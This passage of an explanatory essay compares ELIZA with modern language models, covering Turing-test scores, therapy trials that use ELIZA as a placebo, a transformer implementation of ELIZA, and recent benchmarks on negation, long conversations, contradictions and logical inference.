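*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finnish from September 2026 that allows only a weak comparison with ELIZA. In 36 games with a language model, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. This is very close to chance, but with so few games, the true rate could be as high as about two right verdicts for each wrong one. The model still did better than ELIZA usually does, since judges in the two-partner test were right about ELIZA more than three times as often as they were wrong. However, the two tests differed in language and design, and a few games with a Finnish DOCTOR would have given a better comparison.

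*Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reuses 557 pairs of conversations from the two-partner test, including some with ELIZA, to test whether language models are better than people at identifying the machine.

### How much of the 22 percent is gullibility?

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA partly "to empirically quantify the ELIZA effect", the tendency to see a person in almost anything that answers. But the judges also had other reasons to call ELIZA human, so its score of 22 percent may not measure that effect alone.

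Some judges thought ELIZA was too bad to be a machine, and others were presumably guessing. Judges in the same experiment also mistook a third of the real people for AI, so a verdict of "human" or "AI" after five minutes is unreliable whether the judge is talking to a person or a program.

The score also depends on what judges expect from a computer, and those expectations change over time. Jones and Bergen explain the low score of real people by arguing that a person is easy to recognize when programs are poor, but judges start to suspect everyone as programs improve. A judge in 1966 who had never seen a computer write a sentence might have called ELIZA human far more often. So we can't use the modern figure to fill the gap in the 1967 hospital experiment, or to work out what share of Weizenbaum's subjects believed in a hidden typist.

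The conditions also put ELIZA at a disadvantage. Weizenbaum asked his users to play a patient, but participants in this game weren't told they might meet a therapist, and they were trying to catch machines. People who aren't looking for a machine have less reason to be suspicious, so 22 percent may well underestimate how often ELIZA could deceive them.

The figure shows that most judges notice when a partner ignores what they type, so the language models' scores can't be explained by people accepting any program that responds.

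### Therapy trials

Later chatbots have done less well against ELIZA in trials that measure distress. If a therapy program's users feel better after two weeks, that doesn't show the program works, because people tend to volunteer when they feel bad and often improve anyway. It helps to compare them with people who get no program, but any benefit might still come from the attention or from putting a problem into words. ELIZA offers both of these and no treatment, which makes it something like a placebo.

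Researchers at the University of Manchester compared ELIZA with MYLO (Manage Your Life Online), a program that asks questions meant to help users see a problem differently. In a pilot trial by Gaffney and colleagues (2014), 48 students discussed a problem with one of the two programs. Bird and colleagues (2018) repeated the comparison with 213 participants. In the larger trial, distress fell by similar amounts in both groups, although MYLO's users rated their program as more helpful.

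Eltahawy and colleagues (2024), in *Can robots do therapy?*, tested Woebot, a better-known program that teaches techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy for changing unhelpful patterns of thought. Woebot relieved symptoms no more than the alternatives, which included ELIZA and journaling. The trial was small, so it could have missed a modest advantage.

The trials don't show that ELIZA works as therapy. If two groups improve equally, both programs may have helped, or neither may have. If journaling does as well as Woebot and ELIZA, the benefit may come from writing rather than from a program's replies. To find out, a trial would also need a group that neither wrote nor used a chatbot.

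When a program does beat ELIZA, the comparison may exaggerate the program's benefit. Patients can't tell a good placebo from the treatment, but ELIZA is easy to tell from a modern chatbot. In the 2023 experiment on expectations, ELIZA's users agreed almost unanimously that it often made no sense. People who hoped for help and got WE WERE DISCUSSING YOU - NOT ME may report feeling worse because they were irritated, which would make the other program look better. The MYLO result at least shows that people don't necessarily benefit more from a program they like more.

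### A low bar

Jones and Bergen concede that someone could always ask for a more demanding baseline than ELIZA. The worry is reasonable, because judges who catch ELIZA have shown only that they notice irrelevant replies, and they might still accept any program whose replies are relevant. GPT-4o's score of 21 percent in the two-partner test partly answers this worry. GPT-4o could follow a conversation, yet judges identified it as the machine about as often as they did ELIZA. Relevance alone wasn't enough to fool them, and the persona made much of the difference.

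But the personas worked largely through style. In the 2023 test, prompts that asked for more spelling mistakes generally scored higher, and Weintraub had used the same trick in 1991. In 2024, 43 percent of the judges' reasons concerned linguistic style, and only 10 percent concerned knowledge or reasoning. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

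Philosophers still disagree about what follows when a program passes. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes three positions. Some people take passing as a sign of thought, some accept that language models have passed but deny that they are intelligent, and some deny that they have passed. ELIZA's score can't settle this. Weizenbaum's criterion was whether a program can draw valid conclusions from what someone tells it, and neither a judge's verdict nor a fall in distress measures that. A researcher would have to tell ELIZA and a later chatbot the same facts, such as that a man isn't married and that his wife left in May, and compare the conclusions they draw.

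ELIZA now also serves as a baseline in research on consciousness. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) estimates how likely various systems are to be conscious according to a range of theories, starting each time from a probability of one in six. ELIZA was included to check that theories which favor language models don't also favor any program with slightly humanlike behavior. Every theory passed, lowering ELIZA's probability to 3 percent or less. But this check has the same limit as the one in the Turing tests, because a theory can rate ELIZA low and still rate another program too high just because it talks better.

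## How far have language models left ELIZA's limits behind?

Current language models have overcome most of ELIZA's limits when a single message contains everything they need. In longer conversations, they still lose track of what the user wants, but for different reasons. ELIZA deleted most of what people typed, while a language model receives the whole conversation and sometimes uses the wrong part of it.

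A language model uses a network instead of a script. Training tunes the network's very large number of values, called weights, until it predicts the next word of a text well. To produce a reply, the chatbot's software feeds the network the conversation so far, including the chatbot's earlier replies. The network assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

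Most current language models are transformers, which process text in layers. In each layer, components called attention heads let every word draw on information from the words before it. A remark about a wife can therefore influence how the model handles "she" fifty sentences later, without a hand-written rule connecting the two.

### ELIZA in a transformer

In *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024), Friedman, Panigrahi and Chen worked out how a transformer could carry out ELIZA's procedure. They wrote much of the design in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer, but did not convert it into weights. Their slightly simplified version of ELIZA ranks patterns instead of keywords, and it brings back a stored remark whenever no pattern matches, without waiting for a counter.

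The transformer first separates the turns by counting the markers that show who is speaking. It then matches patterns one element per layer, so longer patterns need more layers. For a fixed word such as YOU, an attention head checks whether the pattern matched up to the word just before. For a 0, another head checks whether the pattern matched up to any earlier point in the same input. The network tests all the patterns at once, so a larger script needs a wider network.

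For the remaining jobs, Friedman and colleagues found two possible methods each, one that counts and one that rereads the text:

| Job | By counting | By rereading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy part of the input into the reply | calculate the position of the next word | find where the last few words occurred in the input and copy what came next |
| Choose the next template | count how often the pattern has matched | find the last reply to this pattern and use the template after it |
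| Choose a stored remark | add 1 for each remark stored and subtract 1 for each one used | count the earlier replies that used a stored remark |

They then trained ordinary transformers from scratch on 100,000 artificial ELIZA conversations to see which methods the networks would learn. The conversations used the 26 letters of the alphabet as words, and the script had 32 patterns. The training data contained the transcripts but not the rules.

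The networks soon learned to choose the right template but took longer to learn to fill it in correctly, and they made more errors when they had more words to copy. Most of them copied by finding the last few words they had written in the input and adding the word that came next, which fails when a phrase occurs twice. In "the man who saw the man who left", a network that looks back only two words finds "man who" in two places and can't tell whether "saw" or "left" comes next. Networks trained on text with little repetition did badly on repetitive text. The network that did best on both kinds of text had trained on a moderate amount of repetition, and it relied more on the position of words.

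The networks also made errors with stored remarks, especially when the remark was far back or they had already stored and used several. After using up all the stored remarks, they sometimes failed to give the correct stock reply.

Friedman and colleagues tested how the networks kept track of templates and stored remarks by editing an earlier reply in the transcript. When they swapped in a different template, the network usually continued from that one. When they replaced a stored remark with a stock remark, the network usually brought up the same stored remark again. The networks were therefore using the transcript as their record, whereas Weizenbaum's program keeps its counts in memory, separately from the conversation, and would have ignored the edits.

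The experiment shows that a transformer can do what ELIZA does, and that a network trained on ELIZA's conversations may reach the same replies by another method. It used small networks trained on strings of letters and did not examine any real chatbot, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT contains a version of ELIZA.

### Negation

DOCTOR replies to "I am not unhappy" with sympathy because none of its patterns contains "not". Language models do respond to the word, but not reliably. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid would have been a good answer to the second. When a model answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated question 37 to 71 percent of the time, depending on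 the model. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 40 percent of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52 percent.

A model might treat the "not" in "What is not the capital of Spain?" as a typing error, because people rarely ask such questions. Yoon and colleagues also looked inside four of the open models and found a more specific cause. The "not" weakened the attention heads that retrieve "Madrid", strengthened others that favor answering with a city, and activated parts of the network that favor a particular alternative, such as "Paris". This suppression failed when the support for "Madrid" was too strong, so the models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident of it. People would probably make this mistake less often when they were more confident, because knowing the capital makes it easier to name a different city.

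The same Claude model made no mistakes with "not" in logic puzzles. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, had a computer generate sets of rules of the form "proposition x is true if y is not true". Some of the rules formed loops, such as *b* is true if *c* is not, *c* is true if *d* is not, and *d* is true if *b* is not. If *b* is true, then *c* must be false, which makes *d* true, which makes *b* false. Logicians have several conventions for such cases, and the prompt specified which one to use.

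Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol followed the convention every time in the main test. An older model, o4-mini, scored 95 percent. It sometimes identified that a loop had no definite answer but then treated "undefined" as "false". Three smaller open models scored between 31 and 74 percent, depending on the model and the convention.

The two results are compatible if suppression is the problem, because a made-up proposition has no well-known answer to suppress. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy also differs greatly depending on whether the same negation is written as a prefix, such as "un-", or as the word "not". ELIZA has an extreme form of this problem, because it treats "unhappy" and "not happy" as opposites.

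### Distant references

DOCTOR cannot work out what "it" or "she" refers to. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability and five others in 209 Chinese dialogues of 12 to 76 turns. In one, the user explains how to handle tickets about refund evidence and much later mentions a ticket about resubmitting documents. The user then asks, "Does it still go that way?" The user is asking about the refund rule, but a model may take the question to be about the more recent ticket.

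Another dialogue tests whether a model can use a detail the user mentioned in passing. The user complains that the couch is covered in cat hair and, more than 40 turns later, asks for ten easy flowers, suggesting lilies and roses. The model should leave out lilies because they are toxic to cats. DOCTOR might store a remark about "my couch" and repeat it later, but it couldn't use the remark to change a list of flowers.

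GPT-5.5 did best of the 22 configurations tested, but it met every requirement in only 41 percent of its responses. This doesn't mean it misunderstands most long conversations, because a task could have up to 176 requirements, and Ye and colleagues chose the 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty.

According to *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), an earlier study found that language models beat older rule-based programs at finding all the expressions in a text that refer to the same thing, but did not beat models trained specially for the task.

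### Information that arrives in pieces

ELIZA stops reading at the first comma or period after it finds a keyword. A language model receives all the text that fits in its context window, which is the amount it can process at once. For some models, that is now a million tokens (words or pieces of words), though a model may still fail to use some of the text it receives.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took tasks that models could do well and had a simulated user reveal the details one at a time. In one task, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. A model that is told about the melting last might already have answered three hours.

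All 15 models got worse, by an average of 39 percent across six kinds of task. When the researchers listed the same pieces in a single message, the models kept 95 percent of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces wasn't the main problem. A model's best attempts at a task were only 16 percent worse, but the gap between its best and worst attempts more than doubled.

The models often answered too early, guessing at missing details, and then relied too heavily on their own wrong answers. They also gave too much weight to the first and last turns and too little to the middle ones. Their reliance on earlier answers resembles how Friedman's small networks used their own replies as a record, but nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

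Newer models handled a milder version of this test much better. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) reports that GPT 5.5 solved 99 percent of a set of school math problems from a single message and 96 percent when the user left some details for two later steps. Its score fell further when the user changed course, to 87.5 percent with two switches between related tasks and to 80.5 percent with a combination of switches, corrections and late details.

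Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, found much larger losses. They used tasks from the 2025 experiment, again split into many pieces, and tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. They also had the simulated user ask for clarification or propose a change, such as buying two bags instead of four, and then accept or reject it. The average scores were:

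| How the model got the task | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| All in one message | 92% |
| In pieces | 55% |
| In pieces, with extra questions that change nothing | 51% |
| In pieces, with a change that the user accepts | 50% |
| In pieces, with a change that the user rejects | 47% |

The loss varied by subject. GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 96 to 93 percent in programming but from 94 to 43 percent on database questions. When the database questions came in pieces, five of the eight models scored 42 or 43 percent. Those scores are suspiciously similar, so part of the loss may come from the wording or scoring of these questions. Higher scores are possible, though, since extra training raised one of the five models to 64 percent.

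Rejected changes reduced scores the most. When a model had solved a task without the proposed change but failed after the user rejected the change, about 60 percent of the wrong answers contained something from the rejected proposal. ELIZA would be unlikely to carry over withdrawn material in this way because it forgets almost everything the user says.

Real users also change the subject or ask follow-up questions. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test based on real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75 on the first question to 59 on the next. But follow-up questions may simply be harder.

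Researchers disagree about the cause of these losses. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models have the necessary ability but misread what the user intends. Results from Tack and colleagues suggest that misreading accounts for much of the loss, but not all of it. When they restated at every turn everything the user currently wanted, GPT 5.5's score on database questions after changes of task rose from 65 to 75 percent, still below the 80 percent it got from a single message.

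Training can also help. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to answer a request spread over several messages as they would answer it in one, and the models recovered 92 to 100 percent of their single-message performance. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents and found at least one that lost almost nothing when the question arrived in pieces. The problem is therefore not inherent in language models, whereas ELIZA would need a different program to combine facts from separate messages in any general way.

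### Contradictions

Weizenbaum wanted a program that would detect the contradiction if a user said he wasn't married and later mentioned his wife. Today's models can have both statements in their input, but they don't always detect the contradiction.

*SubtleMemory* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested AI assistants on histories averaging 236 conversations, some of which contained contradictory statements. Histories like these are often too long to process in full each time, so assistants use memory systems that save and retrieve selected information. With the best stand-alone memory system, GPT-5.4 handled 50 percent of the contradictions correctly. When the researchers gave it the relevant conversations directly, it handled 69 percent. It scored 95 percent when the statements were similar but compatible and it had to work out which one applied. Retrieval therefore causes some of the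 errors, but the model often failed to treat statements as contradictory even when both were in its input.

Very long single conversations are also difficult for language models. In *Beyond a Million Tokens*, Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025) built 100 artificial conversations of up to 10 million tokens and asked models questions about them. Some questions required noticing a contradiction. Even models with million-token context windows did worse as the conversations grew.

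A model that can search the record may do better. *Context as an Environment* (2026) describes an AI agent that had to search one of the longest of these conversations to find out whether a woman called Pamela had ever helped with vendors or setup at the user's events. The user had made contradictory statements about this. The agent looked for evidence on both sides, found the earlier claim and the later correction, and checked that the user hadn't changed the story again. This took ten steps and just over two minutes. It is only one success, picked as an illustration, but the agent did what Weizenbaum had hoped a future program would do.

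### Drawing valid conclusions

Weizenbaum judged understanding by whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what he is told. The logic puzzles test this directly, and two current models got all of them right. A computer generated the puzzles for the test, so the models couldn't have found the answers in their training data. DOCTOR could only repeat conclusions that Weizenbaum had drawn in advance.

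Wang and colleagues also checked whether answers depended on what the model had been told. They asked GPT-5.4 to answer 815 general-knowledge questions about facts from the conversations. It answered 1 percent correctly from the questions alone and 95 percent when it also had the relevant parts of the conversations. Some answers required combining several facts.

By this criterion, the best models in these tests understand a set of facts that a user states clearly and all at once. They do so less reliably when the user adds, corrects and withdraws facts over a conversation, which is closer to the case Weizenbaum had in mind. Companies have since released newer models, which may do better.

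Someone could reject the criterion and argue that understanding requires more than valid conclusions, such as experience of the things the words refer to. Weizenbaum made a similar point about therapists in 1976. On that view, even a perfect score wouldn't show understanding, so the models' remaining mistakes are not the reason they lack it.

### Are language models a larger ELIZA?

Tellez (2026), in *LLMs or ELIZA on steroids*, writes that people have spent sixty years making ELIZA bigger and asks whether they have made it smarter. Baldur Bjarnason argued in a 2023 essay that chatbots reproduce the mechanisms of a psychic's con, in which the psychic makes vague statements and leaves the client to find a personal meaning in them. Freethought Blogs' *A psychic’s con* (2025) objected that the essay's title and some of its early statements push readers toward skepticism before it has made its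 case.

The comparison is largely right about users. People still find meaning that a program didn't put there, as Garfinkel's students did with random answers, and a casual style still makes a program seem more human in a Turing test. A language model's answers can also hide its misunderstandings, a fault Weizenbaum criticized in ELIZA. The models in the 2025 experiment tended to guess at missing details instead of asking. If a model overlooks a user's cat and suggests lilies, which are poisonous to cats, the user may still find the suggestion helpful. In this respect a language model can be worse than DOCTOR, because PLEASE GO ON gives the user no false information.

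But a user's generous interpretation can't explain the results of most of these tests. A client can find personal meaning in a vague remark, but a wrong database query won't return the right records however someone interprets it. In the math, programming and logic tests, a program checked the answer.

The comparison is much weaker as a description of the programs. A bigger ELIZA would have a longer script, with more keywords and fewer gaps, but it would still reduce each input to one phrase and keep almost nothing from earlier inputs. A language model has neither restriction, and it learned from examples what a script writer would have had to anticipate.

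*Against LLM reductionism* argues against the broader charge that language models only match patterns or look up answers in an enormous table. The look-up explanation doesn't fit the newly generated logic puzzles. "Pattern matching" is harder to refute because it can describe almost anything. ELIZA itself does little besides match patterns and rearrange text, yet with a suitable script it can carry out any computation. Calling a program a pattern matcher therefore sets no limit on what it can do.

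The same essay discusses Gary Marcus, a critic of language models who says that they are unreliable and lack "cognitive models of the world". The long-conversation tests clearly support his claim that they are unreliable. The work on negation gives some support to his deeper criticism, since the models suppressed "Madrid" instead of using their knowledge of the capital to rule it out. But that work covers only one kind of question, and a model that solves every logic puzzle in a test is doing more than following this shortcut.

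ELIZA's failures are still easier to explain than a language model's. Anyone can read DOCTOR's script and see that it has no rule for "not". Yoon and colleagues had to alter the internal activity of several language models to find out why the models kept answering "Madrid".
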